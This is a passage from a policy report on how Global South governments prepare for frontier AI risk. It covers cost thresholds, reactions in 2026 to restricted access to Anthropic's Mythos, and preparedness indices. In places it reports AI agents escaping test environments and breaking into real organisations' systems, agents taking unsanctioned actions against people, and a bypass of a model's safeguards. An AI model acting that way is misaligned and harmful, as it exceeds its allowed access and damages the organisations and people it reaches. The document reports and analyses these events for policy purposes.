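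$$p^* = \frac{C}{fL} = \frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.05 \times \$10\text{ billion}} = 4\%$$

where $C$ is the cost, $f$ the fraction of the loss avoided and $L$ the loss. Over five years, 4% is about 0.8% a year. All of these figures are illustrative.

| Change to the starting case | The loss must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Programme costs $100 million | 20% |
| Programme avoids only 1% of the loss | 20% |
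| Programme avoids 20% of the loss | 1% |
| Loss is $1 billion | 40% |
| Loss is $50 billion | 0.8% |
| Loss is $1 billion and programme avoids only 1% of it | 200%, so it never pays |

The threshold is proportional to the cost and inversely proportional to both the loss and the fraction of it avoided. Of the three, a finance ministry knows the cost best, and it can make a fair guess at the loss from a week without electronic payments. The fraction avoided, $f$, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how good the staff are and whether anyone listens to them. If nobody reads a safety institute's reports, $f$ is zero and no probability is high enough to justify the institute's cost.

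The value of preparation also depends on the kind of disaster. Backups and drills could plausibly avoid 5% of the damage from a cyberattack, or much more, but they would avoid almost none of the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence. Supporters of spending on that risk can reply that the loss would be vastly larger. If preparation avoided only 0.1% of a $500 billion loss, the threshold would again be 4%. But the 0.1% figure is more or less made up, and a treasury would be right to distrust it. The calculation works best for medium-sized disasters that could happen with or without superintelligence.

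A poor country also needs preparedness to do more than break even. If a clinic programme returns three dollars of benefit for every dollar spent, preparedness has to match that return, which triples the threshold from 4% to 12%. Delay also raises the threshold. A government that discounts the future at 10% a year and expects the loss in five years would need a probability of about 6.4% to break even. But some preparation is useful in ordinary years too. Payment backups are just as useful after a flood or a botched software update, and counting those benefits lowers the threshold.

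A competent team costs a small country as much as a large one, but the small country has less to lose. If a $20 million team would avoid 5% of the losses from a disaster, a country that could lose $1 billion would need a 40% chance of disaster to justify paying for the team alone. If 20 such countries split the cost and each still avoided 5% of its losses, each would pay $1 million and break even at a 2% chance of disaster. This is a strong argument for a shared institute, as long as members would get as much help from it as from one of their own.

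Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint for the larger countries. Twenty million dollars is under 2% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and Brazil has already set aside about that much for AI regulation and governance, at the exchange rate of the time. Spread over five years, $20 million would pay each year for 25 engineers at $50,000 each and ten testers' use of frontier agents at $150,000 each, with $1.25 million left for drills and backups. If India or Brazil doesn't fund this, it is probably because officials think the risk is below the threshold, doubt that preparation would work, or haven't considered the question.

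The last possibility may be the most common. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers are damaging their own positions because they don't realise how far and how fast AI is advancing. He was writing about advanced economies, which have plenty of money. Employing a few officials to use the newest models every week and write reports that a minister reads would cost far less than $20 million.

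## How governments reacted to the events of 2026

Between April and December 2026, several events gave ministers reason to think about frontier AI, even if they never had before. An American company built a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in the software used by banks and power grids, and gave only a few countries access. The US government then briefly cut off all foreign access. AI agents broke into real companies' systems, the heads of leading laboratories asked for slower development, and AI produced new results in cryptography. Officials had to decide quickly what worried them most, so their reactions are in some ways better evidence of their priorities than strategies they wrote under less pressure.

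### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing. The project became public on 7 April, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. The 11 partners Anthropic named were all American, and Britain was the only other country with access, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and confirmed that it could carry out complex cyberattacks that no earlier model had completed.

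| Date in 2026 | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations; outside the United States, only Britain |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Mythos 5 for every customer after a US order |
| From 1 July | Anthropic restores the related model Fable, with Mythos to follow |
| 23 September | Seven Latin American governments still report no access |
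| 3 November | Indian officials confirm that the national cyber agency has access |

Governments without access to the model reacted within weeks. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times but could not agree on terms for access. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency got only a meeting in San Francisco. Neither China nor Russia made a major public statement.

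Finance officials also tried to act together. The G7's finance chiefs discussed an international framework for governing AI in mid-April, though PYMNTS reports that the next steps were unclear. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs, according to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. Officials from member countries, which include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but not Ghana, Kenya or Nigeria, therefore had a way to learn about Mythos without using it.

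Some of the pressure for access to Mythos was commercial. The president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, wanted to prevent misuse but also to avoid "competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). In India, the payment firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 pressed Anthropic to let them use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). A bank that finds its own flaws first is safer and has an advantage over its rivals, so a request for access is only weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

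Anthropic extended the programme in June, mostly to organisations whose software or services many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays a Financial Times report, names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one in the Global South, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, though at least two countries are missing from the list.

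Even in countries on the list, the most important institutions could lack access to the model. In June, Capital Brief confirmed that Australia's four big banks and the grid operator Transgrid had no access.

### What the excluded countries did

In September officials from seven Latin American countries described difficulty getting access to Mythos, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). They had similar difficulty with Daybreak, OpenAI's rival programme. Two Brazilian officials said they had approached Anthropic's representatives and learned that the decision was up to the company's senior leaders. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, which specialises in technology diplomacy, also raised the matter without success.

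Close ties with the United States didn't help much either. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI, whose members were supposed to get priority for American technology. All four were still waiting, as were Mexico and Colombia. But ordinary procedure may explain some of the delay, since the European Union's cybersecurity agency took more than two months to meet the company's security standards.

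Being left out can make a country less safe for a while, even if the programme works as intended. Glasswing's partners find flaws and publish updates that fix them. Attackers then compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, told Folha that this can take days or even hours. Anyone who hasn't installed the update by then is exposed. If attackers need three days, a ministry that takes 30 days to install an update is exposed for 27 days, while one that installs it within a week is exposed for at most four.

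Faster software updates don't require access to Mythos, so they are one of the few defences an excluded government fully controls. Excluded countries also benefit from the programme in the longer run, because they use much of the same software. Anthropic says the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months.

India was initially outside the programme but responded more thoroughly than most countries. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), consulted foreign regulators, Indian lenders and government officials about the risks, according to Retail Banker International. By early June, the RBI had sent advisories about Mythos to the firms it regulates, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. A deputy governor said the bank was fully prepared, though outsiders cannot verify this.

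The *Advisories* of CERT-In, the national cyber agency, now include a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and a guide to auditing the security of AI systems. The agency warned on 9 October of a campaign against lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, and updated the warning in early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026).

By then CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials at the IT ministry promised slow experiments and said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. They supported stricter rules for critical sectors rather than a uniformly tight framework, which would affect everyone. A week earlier, India's telecom regulator had proposed that operators set up AI safety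 committees and report serious AI incidents to it.

India was pursuing both aims at once. News that the government might ban foreign frontier models in critical departments came within a week of the news about CERT-In.

### The June cut-off

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

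The administration also temporarily stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing its GPT-5.6 model, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues. It later lifted both restrictions. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and Mythos soon afterwards.

The order came ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion to more than 15 countries. Many of the new partners had probably not yet passed the security checks, so they lost promised access rather than a tool they were already using. They also learned that the company's invitation was of little use without the US government's consent.

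Commentators in allied countries concentrated on their dependence on US AI. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) asked whether Britain was ready to be cut out of the latest technology, though no other country had been given Mythos earlier than Britain. In Canada, Rieger (2026) treated the order as a question of who controls AI in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. Ministers read such journalism, but it doesn't represent their governments' positions.

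### What the Stanford and Carnegie workshop found

The best summary of the foreign reaction comes from a workshop that Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June, five days after the order and before either model had returned. According to the Stanford FSI memo, other countries worried mainly that the United States had a "kill switch" for AI. The episode also drew attention to what such models might be able to do, but this worried them less.

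According to the memo, cross-border cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents "have not been central" to debates over AI sovereignty, because they often seem remote or less urgent than the economy and access to AI. In poorer countries, people more readily recognise the danger that AI will displace informal workers or make their labour worth less in global supply chains.

If these findings are right, they are a problem for any plan to trade access for safety. The United States could guarantee a country access to frontier models in return for security commitments, but the country would have to value the safety goals, or at least the access, and trust the guarantee. The June order made the guarantee much harder to trust. The offer is also most likely to go to countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and Malawi has little to offer.

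The workshop's listed participants came from civil society, industry and academia, not government, so it is evidence of what informed outsiders thought governments cared about. The findings also draw on the organisers' continuing research, which gives them more weight than one day's conversation would. But the organisers were writing about American strategy and did not poll ministries.

The workshop's subject also matters, because debates about sovereignty are almost by definition about dependence, and experts who study them will hear a lot about it. A government can have that debate in its AI ministry while its central bank worries about attacks on banks. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, had issued its advisories on Mythos less than two weeks before the experts met. Timing may also have influenced the findings, since resentment about losing access would have been strongest in the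 week after the order.

The workshop is therefore decent evidence that dependence dominated the public argument in June, but weak evidence that governments were ignoring the dangers. The Stanford FSI memo says priorities could change if powerful models spread and caused, for example, critical infrastructure failures, a possibility that events over the next few months partly tested.

### Break-ins and calls for a slowdown

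In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and got into another company's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to MK. That rate, about one run in 47,000, is low, but it still produces incidents when laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests. By late September an observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had counted 117 break-ins by autonomous AI, all of which began with American technology, according to Folha.

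These incidents are closer than Mythos to what safety researchers call loss of control, because the models did something their developers hadn't intended. The models were still far from superintelligent.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Amodei repeated the call at the United Nations, while OpenAI argued that the American government should lead international cooperation.

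At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Brazil's President Lula asked for rules on AI and complained that "techno-oligarchs" were ignoring the UN's scientific panel. His complaint was mostly about who makes decisions about AI, although binding rules could also slow development. The BRICS leaders, who met earlier that month, had continued to emphasize growth and access.

India's position disappointed supporters of a slowdown. MK objected that the government had set up forums and missions but had never publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) suggested the government's likely answer, which is that India isn't advancing the frontier of AI and so has more immediate reasons to care about spreading the technology and managing its consequences. That explains why India wouldn't slow its own work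 but not why it wouldn't ask others to slow theirs, since a pause that applied only to frontier models wouldn't affect India's small ones.

Amodei went further on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better prevent misuse. Brazil's government may see this pause differently. If selected organisations can still use the newest models, countries outside the access programmes will have to wait longer while others prepare.

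### The cryptography results

On the same day, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist future quantum computers. The main result was a much faster quantum method for solving certain problems related to those codes. A panel of cryptographers found that the method did not break the new American standards, and the US standards agency said on 3 December that it still had confidence in them.

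A second set of discoveries may matter more. Britain's cyber agency told The Record that these unpublished findings, which are separate from Anthropic's papers, concerned cryptography already in use. The findings led American officials, who saw no immediate and widespread threat, to urge a faster switch to newer cryptography. Governments without access to the findings still have to decide how much to spend on replacing their encryption. India's IT ministry cited advanced AI models in explaining why its consultation paper was late, though the delay alone does not amount to a policy.

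Switching to new codes made sense before November and would still make sense if the alarm proved exaggerated. The work is slow and dull for banks, tax offices and hospitals, many of which don't know which codes their software uses. A first list of those systems would be a better sign that a government is concerned than a speech about quantum computers.

### Central banks that acted

Ghana shows most clearly that some poorer countries treat these dangers as immediate. In November its central bank blamed "agent swarm" attacks for disrupting banking apps and USSD services, the text menus that let people bank on basic phones. In such an attack, one AI agent might map a network while others test stolen passwords, move between systems and collect data. The agents coordinate by posting what they find to a shared "blackboard". Governor Johnson Pandit Asiama told banks to install better fraud monitoring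 and expanded a joint security command centre, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026).

The Bank of Ghana has evidence that outsiders can't see, but it also has a motive to blame a failure on an unusually sophisticated attacker, and ordinary automated attacks can look similar to sophisticated ones. Even so, it gave banks instructions and expanded the command centre, which a declaration alone would not have required.

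Nigeria's central bank has so far relied on warnings. In September its head of payments supervision, Rakiya Yusuf, told bankers to treat cyber risk as a threat to financial stability because one weak firm could spread trouble through the whole system, according to Ujah (2026), in *Nigeria*. On 18 November officials urged banks to limit what AI agents can access, according to EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026), which relied on another newspaper's account of a conference. Losses from digital payment fraud had fallen in 2025, so the officials were probably more worried about future threats than about last year's losses.

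South Africa's reaction is harder to interpret. On 28 September, central bank governor Lesetja Kganyago warned that a cyberattack could start the next global financial crisis. He cited reports that an AI system had infiltrated an Australian government network and called for stronger protection across Africa, according to Channel Africa's *SARB Governor warns cyberattacks could trigger next global financial crisis*.

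By early December the country's financial regulators were asking the public whether firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*) and whether the rules should be tougher (Whitehead, 2026, *South African Financial Regulators Open Consultation on AI in Banking and Insurance*). Both questions make sense after the June cut-off and the break-ins, but the consultation might have happened anyway. *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus* (Malinga, 2026) reported in July that the banking regulator had already issued new standards on cybersecurity and cloud computing and carried out its first national survey of AI in finance.

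The link is weaker still in Brazil. The central bank was tracking how financial firms use AI (Jornal de Brasília, *BC monitora uso de IA por instituições financeiras e mapeia riscos*, 2026) and preparing measures after a record 68 cyber incidents in the financial system by September, 49 of them frauds (Shinohara, *Incidentes cibernéticos batem recorde no sistema financeiro, e BC prepara medidas*, 2026). Criminals may have used AI in some of these incidents, but the figures alone don't show it. Brazil's failed attempts to get Mythos are better evidence that frontier AI worried its officials.

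Singapore's government had already promised in 2023 to test frontier models, so it is hard to tell from Singapore whether the events of 2026 changed government policy.

Most of the officials who acted worked for central banks or cyber agencies. A central bank already has staff, legal powers and a list of firms that must obey it, so it can act without waiting for an AI law. It also finds out quickly when payments stop. A count of AI laws and safety institutes would leave out much of this work and make Ghana look less prepared than it is. But central banks have no mandate to deal with engineered pathogens or an AI that escapes human control. These governments were responding to cyber risk to the financial system, which is only part of near-term superintelligence risk, though probably the part they can do most about.

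### Why a few months cannot settle long-run priorities

Budgets are slow to reflect new events. India's and South Africa's financial years begin on 1 April, so their 2026 budgets took effect a week before Mythos became public. The first full-year budgets that their officials could write with the year's events in mind start in April 2027. Laws and national policies take even longer, as Brazil and South Africa have shown.

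The events also came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. An official who tightened the rules in October might have been reacting to Mythos, the cut-off, the break-ins, the slowdown call or a local fraud. Amodei's second call and the cryptography papers appeared on the same day. Comparing similar countries would help if a shock had hit only some of them, but nearly all of these shocks were global. The attacks in Ghana are an exception, so in a year or two researchers could compare its banking rules with those of neighbours that had no such disruption.

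News coverage distorts the picture further. Journalists report a governor's warning, but seldom the cancellation of the project that followed it. The same government can also react in opposite ways to different shocks, because losing access to a model encourages it to build its own, while a break-in encourages it to test models built by others. If the last big event of 2026 had been another loss of access instead of an encryption scare, sovereignty might have dominated the December headlines again.

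Continued spending after news coverage declines would be much better evidence. Ghana's command centre will need staff and money every year, even when there are no attacks on the banks.

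## Surveys, rankings and counts of preparedness

Several international indices rank countries by their readiness for AI, but most measure how easily a country could adopt it. A country can be very good at adopting AI and still be poorly prepared for frontier risk. Preparedness here means a state's ability to foresee, withstand and respond to harm or disruption from advanced AI, whoever built it.

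### Six parts that an auditor could check

| Part of preparedness | Good evidence | Weaker evidence that is easier to count |
|---|---|---|
| People who can assess frontier models | Published tests of named models by public employees | An institute that exists on paper |
| Cyber defence of critical systems | How many days banks and grid operators take to install urgent updates | A national cybersecurity strategy |
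| Assured access to good AI, or a substitute | A drill in which a ministry switches models | The number of domestic models |
| Emergency plan for a serious AI incident | A named official in charge, and regular exercises | A paragraph on incidents in an AI strategy |
| Support for displaced workers | The share of laid-off workers who get income support or retraining | An announced skills programme |
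| Voice in international rules | Proposals that reached the final text | Signatures and memberships |

Of these six parts, domestic models contribute directly only to access.

Emergency plans are the hardest part of preparedness to check, because nobody seems to have published an international count of them. The closest available evidence is research on incident reporting, which matters because ministers can't respond to incidents they don't hear about. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied use channels borrowed from other kinds of regulation. They also found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report. If an AI agent stole a small sum from each of 300 banks, the government might not hear about it even if every bank followed the rules.

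### What goes into the rankings

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 economies on how ready they were to adopt AI in 2023. The International Monetary Fund rescales each indicator $x$ so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

$$\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

It then averages the indicators within each of four areas (digital infrastructure, human capital and labour markets, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics) and averages the four results.

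Support for displaced workers is the only one of the six parts that the index covers properly. Retraining policies and social protection are two of the 11 indicators for human capital and labour markets, and together make up about 4.5% of the final score. Fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post are two of the ten indicators for infrastructure, and together make up 5%. The IMF uses the reliability of the post to judge whether a country can support online commerce. A government could therefore raise its score by making the post more reliable, but would get no credit for hiring people to test frontier models.

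Singapore had one of the highest scores, 0.80, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. China was 31st with 0.63, India 72nd with 0.49, Sri Lanka 92nd with 0.43 and Bangladesh 113th with 0.38. These positions may now be off by a few places, because in December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of several economies with too little data. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, since many of the indicators measure perceptions.

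The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures preparedness more broadly, as how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) group 69 indicators into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Their January 2026 ranking of 195 countries replaced a December 2025 version that contained incorrect scores.

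Resilience is the pillar closest to preparedness. It covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, and whether it monitors and prepares for new risks to national security. Kenya ranks 68th overall but 18th on resilience, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Its membership of the international network of AI safety institutes may have helped, though Iida and colleagues don't attribute the score to it. Thirteen national strategies in sub-Saharan Africa include a commitment to monitor AI risks, but only four include a detailed method for assessing them.

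The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a group of Beijing institutes led by the computer scientist Yi Zeng, comes closest to the subject. It covers 40 countries and gives credit for national safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, and participation in international meetings and statements. It also includes an established measure of cybersecurity from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Countries with more reported AI incidents score lower, so a country where journalists rarely report AI failures may look safer than it is.

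Zeng's team also scored countries on "existential safety", meaning plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. Government plans make up 60% of the score, and all 40 governments got zero. The other 40% covers companies' plans, which the team scored using grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave six developers in 2024. The best grade was Anthropic's D+. All six companies are in the United States, Britain or China, so every other country scored zero overall. The scoring predates the events of 2026, and its standard seems strict, since the British government got zero even though its institute was already testing frontier models. Still, the result shows that a lack of published plans for the worst outcomes is not unique to the Global South.

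| Part of preparedness | IMF | Oxford Insights | Beijing safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can assess frontier models | No | Barely | Whether a body exists |
| Cyber defence | Secure internet servers only | Partly, under resilience | Yes |
| Access or a substitute | No | Computing power and data | No |
| Emergency plan | No | Preparation for new risks, in general terms | No |
| Displaced workers | Yes | Partly, under resilience | No |
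| Voice in international rules | No | International cooperation | Signatures and attendance |

No index covers all six parts, and a country's rank depends heavily on what each index counts. Denmark has one of the IMF's highest scores and is 11th in the Oxford Insights ranking, but it is 37th of 40 in the Beijing one. China is 31st in the IMF's index, eighth in Oxford Insights' and third in Beijing's. *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, puts China second in a fourth index. India is 27th in the Oxford Insights ranking but among the top three in Stanford University's index of AI "vibrancy", which measures talent, research and start-ups, as TelecomLive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* points out.

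The Beijing ranks also make small differences in score look large. Argentina is 13th with 27.9 points out of 100 and Chile is 30th with 22.1, so 18 countries are within six points of each other. India ranks five places above Brazil but scored only a point and a half higher.

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares human-rights protections in 135 countries. Its second edition, released in Cape Town in July, found that laws and strategies were spreading faster than the institutions to enforce them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. That finding applies to most of the countries discussed above.

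### Brazil, 22nd in the world

Brazil is just ahead of Sweden and Switzerland in the Oxford ranking. It scores 94.8 out of 100 for public-sector adoption, the fourth-highest in the world after Estonia, the UAE and France. Its government is good at putting services online and trying out AI in them.

Brazil has no AI safety institute. CEBRI, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, has proposed one, to be called the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. If Anthropic had given Brazil access to Mythos, no Brazilian body would have had the job of testing it. Brazil has plenty of good computer scientists, and the government could probably have assembled a group from universities, the central bank and the armed forces, but it would have taken a few weeks to settle who was in charge.

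Oxford Insights set out to measure whether a government can use AI for the public's benefit, so an official would be wrong to cite Brazil's rank as evidence that the country could handle a dangerous foreign model. A civil service that adopts AI quickly may even have more to lose when a model fails or a supplier withdraws it.

### Counting safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of what a working institute does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its tests of models before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. It has also attracted technical staff despite paying less than private companies. In July 2026 it reported 19 cases, over ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand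 over a model, so a developer that stopped cooperating could leave it with little to test before release.

Very few developing countries have anything similar. The international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had ten members in July. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

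| Country | National body | In the network? |
|---|---|---|
| India | Safety institute with a thin public record of tests | No |
| Kenya | None that evaluates models; AI commissioner proposed in a bill | Yes |
| Argentina | AI unit in the field of public security | No |
| China | Network of existing institutions | No |
| Brazil | None; a think tank has proposed one | No |

Kenya belongs to the AI safety network despite having no institute of its own, while India has an institute but isn't a member. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the country's technology envoy, represented it at the launch in San Francisco. Someone in Nairobi still has to understand the findings he brings home and decide what to do. Kenya now has a standing cabinet committee on AI, which is the subject of *The Standing Cabinet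 Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. In an emergency, a committee of ministers could be more useful than a laboratory, as long as someone briefs it.

Counting institutions by name can overstate a country's preparedness. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution, but the reference it gives is a government notice about new tools against cybercrime. Police use of AI against fraud doesn't test whether AI itself is dangerous. The index credits Argentina with none of ten international safety activities, so the unit probably explains much of the country's lead over India and Brazil. Counting signatures can also mislead, since South Africa's only credit among those ten activities is for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that individuals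 signed rather than governments.

Apart from China, India is the only developing country with a clear claim to a working institute, and even that claim is doubtful. Neither India nor Kenya appears to have published how many people it has testing frontier models or what it spends on them. By comparison, Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its institute, and Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its own. In US dollars, the Canadian sum is less than twice the $20 million cost of the programme in the break-even calculation.

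Not all rich countries are far ahead. Germany decided to create an AI security institute only in June 2026, after a public debate about Mythos and the country's banks. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that by September four cities were competing to host it, and the government had not yet settled its mandate or decided what would happen when its researchers found a serious risk.

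Some people outside government are trying to fill the gap. At the New Delhi summit, a group that includes Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* (2026), Aneja says that AI is spreading fast through critical sectors in countries whose institutions have little capacity to oversee it. Such a network could train testers and share results, but a laboratory with a dangerous new model may be reluctant to show it to a group without government backing.

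Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from the Fudan centre, argue that inclusion depends more on capability than on formal participation. They write that adding a developing country to a list of signatories is easy compared with enabling it to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and obtain computing power. Kenya, which has an active diplomatic record, has nonetheless gained real influence without a testing laboratory. In December 2025 it led countries at the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI, according to Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. But on a technical subject such as when a model is too dangerous to release, a delegation without its own testers has to rely on other people's assessments.

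### What experts, civil servants and the public think

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts about AI in 2035 and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes the results. Respondents answered one question by placing a slider between 0, meaning that two or three actors could build frontier AI, and 100, meaning that dozens could do so independently. On another question, 0 meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules, and 100 meant that each ran its own competing system.

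Respondents split on who would be able to build frontier AI. Forty-six percent expected that ability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread, with only a tenth near the middle. They agreed much more about governance, which over 80% expected to be more fragmented than coherent. Just over half thought the economic gains would go mainly to a few people in the most developed economies. Most thought that if the Global South became a major player in AI, the cause would be a shift toward smaller models that need less energy, rather than new alliances or clever diplomacy.

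That last answer gives some support to governments that bet on small models. But the question was about becoming a major player, not about safety, and most respondents were far from those countries. Of the 232 who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for under 1%, or at most two people.

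Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over, the largest age group, expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, while the published figures imply that about 57% of those aged 35 to 64 did. The overall majority expecting diffusion therefore comes from the oldest respondents. Nearly everyone had probably answered before the American cut-off of 12 June, which might have changed some minds. Brandt and Segal say they drew respondents from the council's own members and partner institutes and didn't aim for a representative sample.

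The research company Public First ran the nearest thing to a survey of officials in the Global South. It questioned 3,335 public-sector workers online, about 300 in each of ten countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Each country's score combines enthusiasm for AI, training, access to tools, freedom to try new uses, and how common AI is in everyday work. Saudi Arabia scored highest, at 66. India and Singapore scored 58, South Africa 55, Brazil 49, Britain 47 and the United States 45. France scored lowest, at 42.

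Those are good results for countries that want to adopt AI, but the survey was about using AI at work, so it reveals almost nothing about how officials see frontier risk. Only 36% of respondents worked for national governments and 42% were office or operational staff with no managerial role, so few would have any say in an emergency. It would be more useful to ask cyber agencies, central banks and finance ministries how likely they think it is that foreign AI will seriously damage a critical system in their country within five years, and who would be in charge if it did. Nobody seems to have published a survey with these questions.

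Public enthusiasm follows a similar pattern. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a poll in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on an Ipsos series and several other surveys, found that Southeast Asians were consistently the most optimistic and trusted their own governments most to regulate AI. In earlier rounds, Ipsos asked how people felt about products and services that use AI, which brings to mind phones and jobs more than catastrophes. Its online samples in poorer countries also tend to be more urban, educated and connected than the general population. Still, the governments of Indonesia and the Philippines probably face less public pressure to prepare for AI disasters than Canada's does, and may have to act before voters ask them to.

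### Do countries that build models prepare less?

The Oxford resilience score, which is out of 100, is the best available measure for testing whether building small models crowds out work on risk, because it covers enough of the Global South.

| Country | State-backed language model | Oxford rank, of 195 | Resilience score | Beijing safety rank, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Planned | 22 | 67.9 | 20 |
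| Chile | Yes | 50 | 56.5 | 30 |
| India | Yes | 27 | 59.5 | 15 |
| Nigeria | Yes | 70 | 42.7 | Not covered |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | 15 | 57.4 | 11 |
| UAE | Yes | 19 | 43.2 | 19 |
| Ghana | None well known | 78 | 41.8 | Not covered |
| Kenya | None well known | 68 | 70.7 | Not covered |
| Rwanda | None | 74 | 55.6 | Not covered |
| South Africa | None | 65 | 40.8 | 24 |

The six countries with models average 54.5 for resilience, and the four without average 52.2. This gap is too small to be meaningful, because scores within each group differ by 25 points or more. Without Kenya, the average for the countries without models would fall to 46.1. Comparing neighbours at similar incomes shows no clear pattern either, since Nigeria scores much lower than Kenya and about the same as Ghana.

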